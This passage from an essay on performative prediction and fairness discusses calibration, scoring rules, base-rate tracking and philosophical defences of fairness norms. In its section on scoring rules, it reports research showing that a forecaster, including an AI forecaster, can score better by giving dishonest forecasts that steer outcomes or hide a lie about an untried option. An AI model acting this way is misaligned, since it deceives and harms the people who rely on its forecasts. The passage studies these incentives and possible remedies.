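|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing: area A has 60% of the crime (really 50%) | Recording | Meets | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Loans: 20% will default, after retraining | Outcome | Meets | Meets | Meets | Depends on what the bank would have charged | Fails |
| Taxis: 8.4% of the group's hailing riders are robbers | Selection | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets for one driver, fails for all together |
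| Bail: 15% of group A would be arrested again if released | Selection | Meets | No outcome for the detained half | No outcome for the detained half | Depends on whom judges would have released | Fails |
| Coma: all 100 patients will do badly | Outcome | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails for 10 | Fails for 10 |
| Radiotherapy: 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive | Outcome | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets | Fails |
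| Schools: Wisconsin's dropout scores | Outcome, probably small | Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Not tested |

Six of the seven forecasts match the records behind them, but the police forecast meets no other standard.

The two medical forecasts have nearly opposite results. The radiotherapy model was right about what would have happened without it, but wrong once the hospital used it to stop treatment. Retraining would make it right about outcomes when the hospital uses it and wrong about outcomes without it, but would not save any patients. The coma test already resembles a retrained model, because withdrawing life support makes all its forecasts come true, including the ten that would otherwise have been wrong.

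The taxi row has a split entry because a lone driver can't change the 8.4% risk by stopping for the group's riders, but all the drivers together can.

The bail forecast fails the every-action standard because its 15% comes only from the defendants the court released. If the court had released everyone, the rate would have been 30%.

Wisconsin's scores did badly because of ordinary miscalibration. Recalibrating them would probably have fixed most of the row. A forecast with as little influence as these scores seem to have had leaves the outcome much the same, so it tends to pass or fail both standards together.

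### What a calibrated score means for one person

Calibration is a property of a set of cases, but a judge has to decide about one defendant. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that calibration within each group does not guarantee that a score "means the same thing" for members of different groups, because every person belongs to many groups. Many writers on algorithmic fairness say that it does, and they use this claim to connect calibration to individual cases.

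In her example, Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, gets a risk score of 8 out of 10. The score is calibrated by race and by age. Among people who score 8, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds have the outcome, but only 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women do. All four figures are correct, and the judge can't determine from calibration by race which one to use for Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

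Checking more groups helps but doesn't remove the problem. For any imperfect score, someone could define a group that contains only the people it got wrong, and the score would be miscalibrated for that group. Hu also points out that the "same meaning" defence requires knowing that the score is calibrated within the right group for each person. But anyone who had a method for finding that group could look up its rate directly and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

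If a score is calibrated by race, a score of 8 corresponds to the same average risk among Black people as among white people. That is useful to know, even though it doesn't establish Emily's own risk.

Hu's argument is about groups such as women or 20-year-olds, but the same reasoning applies to groups defined by the decision people receive. In the court example, a score of 50% is calibrated once judges use it, yet 40% of the released defendants offend and 55% of the detained ones do. A defendant's risk depends on whether he is released or detained, which, unlike Emily's age, is the judge's choice.

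### Is calibration in use enough?

Some people would say that calibration in use is the only kind of accuracy a forecast can have. On this view, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, and only one outcome happens. If a bank forecasts that 20% of borrowers will default and 20% do, its forecast was true, whatever caused the defaults. The alternatives can also seem too vague to be standards of accuracy, since the default rate without the forecast depends on what the bank would have charged instead.

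Critics reply that when several outcomes are possible, a forecast that picks one of them reflects a choice as well as a fact. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that supports this reply well. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability q, the actual probability of a run is

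q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The product is zero when q is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of those forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. Calibration gives the newspaper no reason to prefer one over another, though the bank would probably survive a forecast of 10% and probably fail after one of 90%.

The choice may not be deliberate. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 55% and keeps updating it to match the resulting probability, it will end up at 10%. If it starts at 65%, it will end up at 90%. A few unusual cases in the old data could determine where it ends up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable forecast to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it.

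The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I apologize", which people use to do something rather than describe something. The newspaper's forecast both describes the chance of a run and, once published, helps set that chance.

Someone who equates accuracy with calibration in use could answer that the choice belongs to the readers, and that the newspaper only reports what they will do. That answer suits people who can't affect the outcome, such as an investor who wants to buy the bank's loans. The investor needs to know that 20% of them will default, and has no use for the default rate at some other price. But the newspaper can choose between forecasts of 10% and 90%, and the bank sets the price, so the answer suits them poorly.

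The critics' claim also doesn't hold in every case. The bank's loan curve had only one calibrated forecast, 20%, so the forecaster had no alternative to choose. The bank chose the pricing policy, and the forecast was that 20% of borrowers would default at the prices the policy set for people with that forecast.

Still, the critics have the better argument, because what would happen under other actions is also a matter of fact. The bank could find out whether only 10% of these borrowers would default at the lowest price by offering that price to a random sample of them. A forecaster can therefore be perfectly calibrated in use and still be ignorant or wrong about facts that matter for the decision.

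### A forecast for each action

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) defines the every-action standard precisely. In its notation, p\*(x, ŷ) is the true probability of the outcome for a person with characteristics x who receives decision ŷ. In the court example, p\* for a given defendant is 40% if the court releases him and 55% if it detains him.

They developed the idea partly with school warning systems in mind. They say accuracy in these systems "can be a paradoxical notion", because a warning that leads to successful help looks wrong. The paradox disappears if the school forecasts the outcome both with and without help, for example a 60% chance of graduating without tutoring and 80% with it.

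Forecasting the outcome of each action also separates prediction from the choice of goal. A bank that wants the most accurate predictions and one that wants the fewest defaults may make different decisions about the same borrower, but both could use p\* to compare the available actions and choose the best one for their goal. Kim and Perdomo call a model that supports good decisions for a range of goals a performative omnipredictor.

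The true p\* may be too complicated for anyone to learn. Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler model can be enough. Suppose the model correctly predicts the average result of the policy it recommends, and also the average result of every rival policy under consideration. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The recommended policy does about as well in reality as the model predicts.
2. According to the model, it does at least as well as every rival.
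3. The rivals also do about as well in reality as the model predicts.

If these predictions are all accurate to within one percentage point, the recommended policy is at most two points worse than the best alternative.

To learn such a model with their method, a forecaster needs data in which people received decisions at random. Even then, a badly chosen model can miss everything important. Here is a version of Kim and Perdomo's example with invented numbers, showing the share of students who graduate:

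| | Tutoring | Mentoring |
|---|---|---|
| Students of type 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Students of type 2 | 20% | 80% |

If schools assign the two programmes at random, half the students of each type and half the students in each programme graduate. A model that adds one effect for the type of student and another for the programme will forecast 50% for everyone. That forecast is calibrated by type and by programme, but a school that relied on it wouldn't know that it could graduate 80% of its students by matching them to the right programme.

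Kim and Perdomo's framework assumes that decisions don't change who is in the population, so it doesn't cover the riders in earlier sections who give up on taxis. It also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, but the risk a taxi driver faces depends on what other drivers do.

Separate forecasts for each possible action can also be correct when no single forecast can be. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who introduce social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds 50%. In this example, there are always many cases without distancing and always few with it. Any single forecast is wrong, because one above 50% leads to few cases and any other leads to many. But the forecast "many cases without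 distancing, few with it" is correct, and it stays correct after the officials act on it.

This works because the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision. If a frightening forecast also made people stay at home voluntarily, the forecaster would have to include their behaviour among the conditions. Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal structure guarantees a correct forecast only when the listed conditions account for all of the forecast's influence.

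### When honest forecasts get worse scores

Someone who pays for forecasts wants the forecaster to report her real beliefs. A scoring rule sets her reward by comparing the forecast with the outcome, and it is proper if she can expect her best score by being honest. The usual example is squared error, where a lower number is better. If the outcome has probability p and she announces q, her expected error is

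(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² measures how far her forecast is from the true probability. The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when p is 50%. If her forecast has no influence on p, the best she can do is announce q = p. If her forecast can change p, as the bank's could in the loan examples, she may do better by giving an inaccurate forecast that pushes p towards 0% or 100%.

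In the bank-run example, the formula gives these results:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The scoring rule gives the same score to the 10% and 90% forecasts, although the 90% forecast probably ruins the bank. It gives its best score to an announcement that a run is certain. That announcement is false, and it makes a run more likely than any of the honest forecasts does.

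*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* had already shown that proper scoring rules can encourage manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this under the paper's model of influence. Oesterheld and colleagues studied influence of any form. A rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best score when the forecast has no influence. They proved that, for every such rule, a dishonest forecast sometimes beats the only honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, an honest forecast between 0% and 100% almost never gets the best score.

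They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The responses were simple and linear, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the problem would be in practice.

For an outcome with only two possibilities, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as the buyer likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But under these rules, a forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small.

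Asking for a forecast for each action creates another opportunity to cheat. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that could describe a company choosing between two advertising campaigns. Campaign A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 25% chance, and the company runs the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the company runs A and her expected error is 0.25. If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company runs B, which halves its chance of success but lowers her expected error to 0.19. Her forecast for B is correct, and nobody finds out that she lied about A, because A never runs.

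Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. The bail forecast in the table has the same fault, even though nobody lied.

They prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this kind of misreporting in general, and suggest two remedies. The company could pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen campaign does, so that she gains nothing by steering the company towards the worse one. A small bonus for accuracy would then encourage her to report the right figure for the campaign that runs. The bonus has to be worth less than the difference between the campaigns, or she might steer the choice again. The bonus doesn't guarantee a correct figure for the campaign that never runs.

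The other remedy is to score only the inaccuracy, (q − p)², and ignore the unpredictability. In the first loan example, the bank's squared error was 0.16 when it forecast 20% and 0.10 when it forecast 0%. The whole 0.16 came from unpredictability, while 0.01 of the 0.10 came from inaccuracy, so the honest forecast of 20% now scores better. A bank can estimate the inaccuracy from many similar loans, but nobody can estimate it from a single bank run. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't help the newspaper choose among its three honest forecasts, since all of them would have an inaccuracy of zero.

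Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest training an AI forecaster to treat the probability of the outcome as fixed while it chooses its forecast, which removes the incentive to steer the outcome. Like a bank's repeated retraining, this training leads to an honest forecast under suitable conditions, but the starting point may affect which one.

### Keeping errors below a limit

A lender may want only to keep its error rate below some limit once its model is in use. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this when the lender's own cut-off affects the data. In its example, the lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is below the cut-off and sends the rest to human reviewers. The error rate is the share of all applicants who are automatically approved and then fall seriously behind on their payments.

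The lender starts by automatically approving nobody, so the error rate is zero. It then relaxes the cut-off in steps, collecting new data after each one. It may take a step only if

estimated error rate + sampling margin + τ × size of step ≤ α.

Here α is the limit, and the estimate comes from applying the new cut-off to the latest data. The sampling margin allows for bad luck in those data, and τ allows for how much applicants might respond to the change. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 30% and the lender wants to relax the cut-off by 0.05. If the estimate is 20%, the margin is 3 points and τ is 1.4, then τ adds 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.07, or 7 points. The total is 20 + 3 + 7 = 30%, so the lender can go ahead.

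The lender chooses a probability, such as 90%, and the method guarantees with that probability that the true error rate stays within the limit at every step. With the same probability, the final error rate falls below the limit by no more than a chosen amount, so the lender isn't much stricter than it needs to be. Both guarantees hold however poor the risk model is. If the lender has too little data to meet its requirements, the method keeps sending every application to a human.

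The guarantee holds only if τ is at least as large as the true strength of the response. The lender usually doesn't know that strength, so it has to guess cautiously from its knowledge of the business, and a higher guess means smaller steps. Li and colleagues tested the method on a real credit dataset with simulated responses, and the error rate stayed within the limit when τ was large enough. The simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk to get approved, but this didn't change whether they would repay.

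The guarantee covers only the error rate in use, so a lender could stay within its limit even if its own interest rates caused every default it counted.

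## Do fairness norms deny facts if predictions make them?

Some critics of fairness norms argue that groups differ in how often an outcome occurs, that a calibrated prediction reflects the difference, and that a norm against stating or using the difference makes people deny a fact. Some of these steps become doubtful when predictions help produce the outcomes. The last is doubtful even without this feedback, because most fairness norms don't regulate what people believe.

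### Belief, statement, action and measurement

A fairness norm can apply to what people believe, say, do or measure.

| What the norm governs | Example | What it costs someone who complies |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Don't assume that a Black man at a club works there | She withholds a conclusion about him |
| Statement | Don't publish default rates by race | She keeps quiet about a true figure |
| Action | Don't set insurance premiums by gender | She leaves a true figure out of a decision |
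| Measurement | Don't ask workers about their ethnicity | She never learns the figure |

To deny a fact is to say or believe that it is false, and none of these examples requires that. The charge also covers hiding and ignoring facts, and that part is partly right, because the lender has to hide its default rates and the insurer has to ignore gender when it sets prices. But people often leave a fact out of a decision for good reasons. A judge who excludes an illegally obtained confession may still think it is true. Critics of that rule object to its consequences, since it frees guilty people, and people can object to a rule about premiums on the same grounds. The liberals in Tetlock and colleagues' insurance experiment mostly objected to the use of the risk figures rather than to their accuracy.

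Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the same distinction for risk scores. Whether a score is equally accurate for two groups bears on what a judge should believe about the people scored. Fairness usually concerns how the judge treats them, so Hellman thinks equal accuracy is a poor measure of it. She pays more attention to the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, but treats a difference between the groups' ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than as proof.

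Norms about measurement can increase the facts available as well as reduce them. Because of the French rule in the table, Glover and colleagues had to guess supermarket cashiers' origins from their names. But a rule that required police to survey crime victims before ranking districts would give the police a figure they didn't have.

Some norms would require people to say false things. If a law made a chatbot answer that two groups default equally often when they don't, the charge that fairness norms deny facts would be correct. The FTC gives a similar example of distorted answers to factual questions. A norm about action can also turn into one about statements if someone complies with it carelessly. Suppose a court wants equal error rates, and its supplier lowers one group's calibrated scores from 60% to 50%, which makes them false. The court could have equalized the error rates by changing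 its cut-offs and leaving the scores alone.

### How feedback weakens the charge

When there is a recording effect, people cite a true figure as evidence for a rate it doesn't measure. In the urn model, an officer who spends 90% of her days in one area records nine times as many crimes there as in the other, even if crime is equally common in both. People can follow a norm against concluding that the first area has nine times as much crime without denying anything true, and they should follow it even if they don't care about fairness.

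An outcome effect leaves the figure true but makes it depend on policy. In the invented loan example, the bank gives group A a cheap loan and group B an expensive one, so 10% of A and 40% of B default, although both groups would default equally often on the same loan. A rule that gives B the cheap loan makes the 40% figure out of date without denying that it was true under the old policy. The disagreement is then about which default rate the bank should bring about.

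Philosophers noticed this problem in beliefs long before anyone wrote about performative prediction. Haslanger (1993), in *On Being Objective and Being Objectified*, describes a man who has power over the women around him and sees that they are submissive. He assumes that what he sees is normal, concludes that women are submissive by nature, and treats them accordingly, which keeps them submissive. He describes their behavior correctly but is wrong about its cause, and he is unlikely to discover his mistake because his own conduct keeps producing the behavior he takes as evidence.

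In *Beyond a Pragmatic Critique of Reason*, Langton (1993) discusses Haslanger's argument and describes the fault in terms of direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. The powerful man's belief is true because the world has come to fit it, so its truth is no sign that he followed the evidence. The same applies to the bank's forecast for group B. It applies much less to an investor who buys the bank's loans, or to a single taxi driver, because neither has the power to make the world fit their beliefs. This direction of fit isn't always bad. For example, Merton's bank stays solvent partly because its depositors believe that it is.

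An accurate generalisation can also mislead people about cases it doesn't cover. Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond Accuracy* that people who accept a statistic also make assumptions, usually without noticing, about where else it would hold. In the taxi example, 8.4% of the group's members who hail taxis are robbers. It would be a mistake for a driver to apply this correct figure to members of the group in a shop, or to a city where every driver stops for them. Munton thinks many kinds of statistical beliefs have this flaw, including ones with no moral content.

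These three philosophers object to what people add to the figure, such as a claim about a group's nature or about what would happen under other conditions. None of them gives a reason to reject the figure itself. Their objection answers critics who infer "B is less responsible" from "B defaults more", but not critics who claim only that B defaults more.

### What the charge keeps

A rate is still a fact even if its cause is unjust. If 40% of a group default because a bank has overcharged them for years, an investor who buys the group's loans will lose money on 40% of them. Someone who can't change a rate, like the lone taxi driver, still has to plan for it. Even an institution that can change a rate may need years to do so, and somebody has to bear the losses until then.

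Many rates depend little on predictions. Wisconsin's dropout labels had no clear effect on graduation, and even the largest plausible effect would explain only part of the 19-point gap between white and Black students. Someone who attributed the whole gap to prediction would be denying a fact. Feedback can also hide a difference, as when patrols prevent burglaries in the areas where burglary is most common.

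More fundamentally, the defence based on feedback fails wherever feedback is absent. In Tetlock and colleagues' scenarios, the houses burn equally often whatever the insurer charges, so a person who wants equal premiums there can't appeal to self-fulfilling forecasts. She can't appeal to them with much confidence in real lending either, because the evidence that higher interest rates cause defaults is limited. If a good experiment found that interest rates had no effect on default, most people who oppose pricing loans by race would still oppose it, which suggests that feedback was never their main reason.

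Fairness norms can also change the facts they are applied to. In Coate and Loury's model, a hiring preference can reduce the number of people who train, and in Liu and colleagues' model, equal lending rates can lower a disadvantaged group's credit scores. So a critic who counts the effects of risk scores on behaviour also has to count the effects of the rule she prefers.

### Hedden's defence of calibration

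If fairness requires calibration, the charge that fairness norms deny facts is backwards, at least for predictions. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration within each group is the only common statistical criterion that may be necessary for a fair prediction. He imagines giving each person a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigning each person to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label, uses that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

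| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with 60%, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails people predicted to get heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads people predicted to get tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The algorithm is as accurate as possible and doesn't use room assignment, yet its error rates differ between the rooms even though the base rates are the same. Hedden concludes that equal error rates can't be necessary for fairness, since this algorithm is perfectly fair without them. He makes the same argument against eight other criteria, including equal overall accuracy. Calibration is the only criterion the argument doesn't rule out, because the algorithm can't violate it.

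He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. But he thinks the remedy is often outside the algorithm. If a charge for driving into a city at rush hour burdens poor drivers, the city can keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a court could keep its score and change its thresholds, or a government could change the conditions that make the groups' rates differ.

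One reply is that different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi that argues this. A risk score infers how one person will behave from what similar people did, whereas a coin's label describes only that coin. A criterion that doesn't matter for coins might therefore matter for risk scores. This weakens the inference from coins to courts, but it doesn't show which other criteria courts need.

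*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether even calibration is necessary for fairness. It sets out three claims that can't all be true: that a lack of calibration is not an unfair bias in job markets, that it is an unfair bias in sentencing, and that the two don't differ in this respect. The chapter argues confidently that people should judge algorithms by the standards they use for ordinary hiring, but it is more tentative about which claim to give up.

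Feedback raises a different problem for Hedden's argument. Reading a coin's label doesn't change how the coin lands, but in the loan example with two groups, the forecast determines who gets the expensive loan. Forecasts of 10% for A and 40% for B are calibrated within each group. So is a forecast of 10% for everybody, because then everybody gets the cheap loan. Calibration therefore doesn't determine which forecasts the bank should choose. Hedden could say that the first pair of forecasts is fair and the pricing policy is not, or he could add a condition that the algorithm must ignore group membership where it can. He considers unlabelled coins, where everyone in one room has a 10% chance of heads and everyone in the other has a 30% chance. A calibrated algorithm has to use the room in that case, and he would allow it. The bank, however, could ignore the groups and still be calibrated.

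### Which base rate should a score track?

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, a criterion that requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, splits this into two demands: the scores may not differ by more than the base rates do, or by less. To illustrate the second demand, he gives the example of women who reoffend much less often than men but get similar risk scores, which he considers plainly unfair. Base rate tracking therefore forbids people to hide a difference between groups, so the charge's third premise, that fairness norms forbid people to state or use such differences, does not hold for it.

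Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that every calibrated score satisfies base rate tracking, because its average in each group equals the group's base rate. But a score can also satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. If the base rates are 67% and 33% and the average scores are 83% and 50%, the score still satisfies it because it overstates both base rates by the same amount, about 17 points.

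They also prove that the criterion conflicts with equal error rates. Write μ for a group's base rate, f⁺ for the average score of its members who don't have the outcome, and f⁻ for the average amount by which the scores of those who do have it fall short of 1. Then

average score − μ = f⁺ − μ(f⁺ + f⁻).

Base rate tracking makes the left side the same for both groups. If f⁺ and f⁻ are also the same for both, then μ must be too, unless the score makes no errors. Comparing ratios instead of differences leads to the same conclusion. So relaxing calibration in this way doesn't avoid the impossibility result.

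A base rate depends on which outcome it counts, and when predictions affect behavior, there are several to choose from. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 40% of people offend if the court releases them and 55% if it detains them until trial. The court detains 60% of A and 20% of B, and police catch 80% of the offenders in A and 60% in B.

| Base rate | Group A | Group B | Difference the scores should show |
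|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded offences under the present policy | 39% | 26% | 13 points |
| Actual offences under the present policy | 49% | 43% | 6 points |
| Actual offences if the court released everyone | 40% | 40% | none |

*Reevaluating COMPAS* applies base rate tracking to the American risk score by comparing each ethnic group's average score with its measured recidivism. This comparison, which corresponds to the first row, can show that the score exaggerates group differences in the records, but not whether the records exaggerate group differences in behaviour.

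The best row to use depends on what the person using the score can change. The first row suits someone predicting the police's workload. An official who has to estimate how many offences the present policy will lead to needs the second. A judge deciding whether to release someone can change that policy, so she should use the last row, together with the corresponding figures for detention. The criterion should apply separately to each decision she could make. In the example, her scores should show no difference between A and B for either release or detention.

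Eva finds a similar problem in a rival view, the proposal by Dwork and colleagues that a fair algorithm should treat similar individuals similarly. Eva objects that someone has to measure similarity first, and that if a second algorithm does it, nobody has checked whether that one is fair. Base rates can have the same problem. Anyone can count outcomes, but if an earlier algorithm sent the patrols or set the bail, it helped to produce the outcomes being counted, so its fairness needs checking too.

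Even a perfect forecast has this problem. In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, Stewart (2024) suggests judging a criterion by what it would require if applied to every possible group, down to single individuals. Calibration would then require a forecast that is certain and correct about everyone, which Stewart thinks would be sufficient for fair assessment. Base rate tracking leads to the same ideal whenever some people have the outcome and others don't. The ratio version of base rate tracking requires less, since a forecaster could give everyone who has the outcome the same score, such as 30%, as long as everyone else got zero.

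Perfect accuracy is enough for fairness only if the forecast didn't make itself come true. Doctors withdrew life support from the hundred coma patients after a test predicted a poor outcome for all of them, and all of them died. The forecast was perfectly accurate for these patients, and calibrated for every group among them, but ten of them would have recovered with treatment.

### Reasons that don't depend on feedback

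Some philosophers defend fairness norms on grounds that would hold even if predictions changed nothing. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), Hellman argues that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse by treating its victims badly because of its effects. One of her examples is an insurer that charges women more because their partners have beaten them. These women may be more likely to file claims, and the higher premium need not make them any more likely to be beaten. Even if the insurer's figures are correct, charging these women more adds to a wrong that someone else has done.

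This argument assumes the base rate is correct and concerns how it arose, so it can't involve denying the rate. It also covers cases that the feedback defence misses, such as fire insurance in a district that past discrimination left with unsafe housing. But past injustice affects almost everything about people, including their savings, health and schooling, and an insurer can't disregard all of that. Hellman treats the duty as a reason that other reasons can outweigh, which makes it more plausible but leaves open how much an insurer should pay for a wrong it didn't commit.

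Basu's argument comes closer to what critics fear because it concerns belief itself. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), she considers someone who believes, because of a customer's race, that he is a bad tipper. She argues that this belief can wrong the customer even if the evidence supports it and nobody treats him any worse. She points out that in an unjust society, the evidence may well support many such beliefs.

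Hedden recounts a much-discussed case from 1995. The Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Suppose that nine out of ten Black men in the club that night were staff (an invented figure). Basu could accept that figure and still say that the woman shouldn't have concluded that Franklin was staff. Basu and others defend a view called moral encroachment, on which the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence it needs. On this view, the woman has to suspend judgment about Franklin, but she doesn't have to deny the statistic.

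It is harder to say whether the norm also applies to probabilities. If the woman may think it 90% likely that Franklin is staff, the norm limits only the conclusion she draws from her statistics. If she has to think it less likely than her evidence suggests, the norm makes her estimate miscalibrated, and the charge that it denies facts is right. Defenders of Basu's view have good reason to apply the norm only to conclusions. Otherwise they would have to say how far the woman should lower her estimate, and a risk score that followed their advice would be miscalibrated.

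Gendler, who brought Franklin's story into philosophy in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), argues that fairness does put people at an epistemic disadvantage. In a society where race affects so much, a person who rejects racism either fails to take in some information about how groups differ, or takes it in and spends mental effort controlling the associations that come with it. A person who doesn't object to racism can take in the same information without that effort.

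How much she loses depends on what else she could find out. At the Cosmos Club the woman would have lost very little, because by Franklin's account all the attendants wore uniforms, and she could have looked for one. A doctor who had trained herself never to notice ancestry might lose more, because sickle-cell disease is more common among people with African ancestry and she might take longer to diagnose it. But if a recording effect produced the figure, a person who never learns it may lose nothing, and may even be better informed.

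### Changing the rates instead of overriding them

If base rates respond to decisions, an institution might try to make them equal. If it succeeded, the impossibility result would no longer apply, because it holds only when base rates differ. Researchers have worked out when equalizing base rates is possible in theory, and it usually requires treating the groups differently.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) models an employer who hires everyone who scores above a pass mark in an interview, and workers who decide how far to improve their skills in response. One group starts with lower skills or finds it harder to improve them. If the employer uses the same pass mark for both groups, the groups never become equally productive. To close the gap, the employer has to give the disadvantaged group a stronger incentive to improve. But in this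 model, only a common pass mark gives both groups the same error rates, so the employer can't equalize both productivity and error rates.

The difficulty arises because the employer can adjust only the pass mark. In a richer version of the model, workers have many skills, some of which they can't change, and the employer decides how much each one counts. The weights on skills that workers can improve affect what they learn, while the other weights affect only whom the employer hires. With enough skills of both kinds, the employer can make the groups equally productive in the long run, hire from them at the same rate and make errors about them equally often.

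Somerstep and colleagues call this last result "equality of treatment", which overstates it. The groups have equal hiring and error rates, but the weights differ by group, so two people with identical interview results can have different chances of getting the job. The employer also needs to know how workers will respond to any set of weights, and the results don't cover workers who apply before the groups become equal.

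Penn and Patty's scheme, in which an institution equalises error rates and then adjusts what a decision is worth to each group, makes the price easier to see. In Penn and Patty's model, a person complies with a rule if

cost of complying ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR).

The stakes are the value of getting a favourable decision rather than an unfavourable one. TPR is the chance that someone who complies gets the favourable decision, and FPR is the chance that someone who doesn't comply gets it. Suppose these chances are 80% and 30% for both groups (invented figures). If the stakes are 4 units, everyone whose cost of complying is at most 4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2 units will comply.

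The table applies these figures to the paper's three examples. Each group's costs follow a bell curve with the average and standard deviation shown, and people with a negative cost would comply without any incentive.

| Costs in group X | Costs in group Y | Comply without incentives (X / Y) | Stakes (X / Y) | Comply with them (X / Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average 0, s.d. 1 | average 1, s.d. 1 | 50% / 16% | 0 / 2 | 50% / 50% |
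| average 0, s.d. 2 | average 1, s.d. 1 | 50% / 16% | 4 / 4 | 84% / 84% |
| average 0, s.d. 2 | average −1, s.d. 1 | 50% / 84% | −4 / −4 | 16% / 16% |

In the first row, complying is more burdensome for Y across the whole range, so no common stakes can make the groups equal. The same favourable decision has to be worth 2 units more to a member of Y than to a member of X, as with stakes of 0 for X and 2 for Y, or 2 and 4. In the second row, one incentive for everybody raises both groups to the same level of compliance. In the third row, the only common stakes that work turn the favourable decision into a penalty, so the institution makes the groups equal by discouraging both from complying.

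Penn and Patty show that the happy case survives small changes in people's costs, so it isn't a rare coincidence. But their model covers only behaviour, such as paying tax, that people choose knowing how the institution will classify them. It excludes past crimes and medical diagnoses. Their proof that a scheme always exists relies on a crude classifier that gives the favourable decision to half of the people who don't comply. They use this classifier to show that equality is possible and don't recommend adopting it.

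All these schemes depend on accurate statistics about groups. An employer can't choose the right incentive for each group, or find out whether the gap has closed, without measuring both groups. So a norm that aims to change base rates depends on the very facts that fairness norms are accused of denying. It conflicts with another fairness norm, that institutions should ignore group membership.

### Oakland's drug records and Harris County's jail

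A rule forbidding Oakland's police to treat drug arrests as a measure of drug use would not deny any recorded arrest. The neighbourhoods with the most arrests had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city, while the survey-based estimate of drug use was about the same everywhere. The arrests therefore don't show that drug use was higher in those neighbourhoods, and the rule would stop police from concluding that it was.

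The charge of denying facts would be justified against some stronger rules. If officials had to say that drug crime is equally common in every street, they would be claiming more than anyone knows, because the survey-based estimate is rough and drug dealing may well be concentrated in certain places. A ban on publishing arrests by neighbourhood would hide true figures. It would also have hurt the people it was meant to protect, since Lum and Isaac needed those figures to show how unevenly the police enforced drug laws.

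Estimates from Harris County, Texas, can illustrate an outcome effect. They put new charges at 41 per 100 released misdemeanour defendants and 51 per 100 detained ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that group A has 59 new charges per 100 people and group B has 44, and that the court detains 60% of A and 30% of B. If detention causes the whole difference between 41 and 51, detaining A at B's rate would lower A's figure by 3, to 56, so the court's own decisions account for 3 points of the 15-point gap.

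The court created only 3 of the gap's 15 points, so it is a mistake to tell the court to take the whole gap as given, as a critic of fairness norms might, or to say that the court created all of it, as a defender might. A rule against detaining people because of their group's rate doesn't commit anyone to either mistake. But the rule may allow some offences that detention would have prevented while it lasted.

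The 3 points might also turn out to be zero. The study of Philadelphia and Miami, which had a stronger design, found no net effect of detention on future crime. In that case the court couldn't justify the rule as a way to reduce the difference in crime. It would need other reasons, such as Hellman's duty not to compound injustice, or the same study's evidence that detention makes people more likely to be convicted and less likely to have a job.
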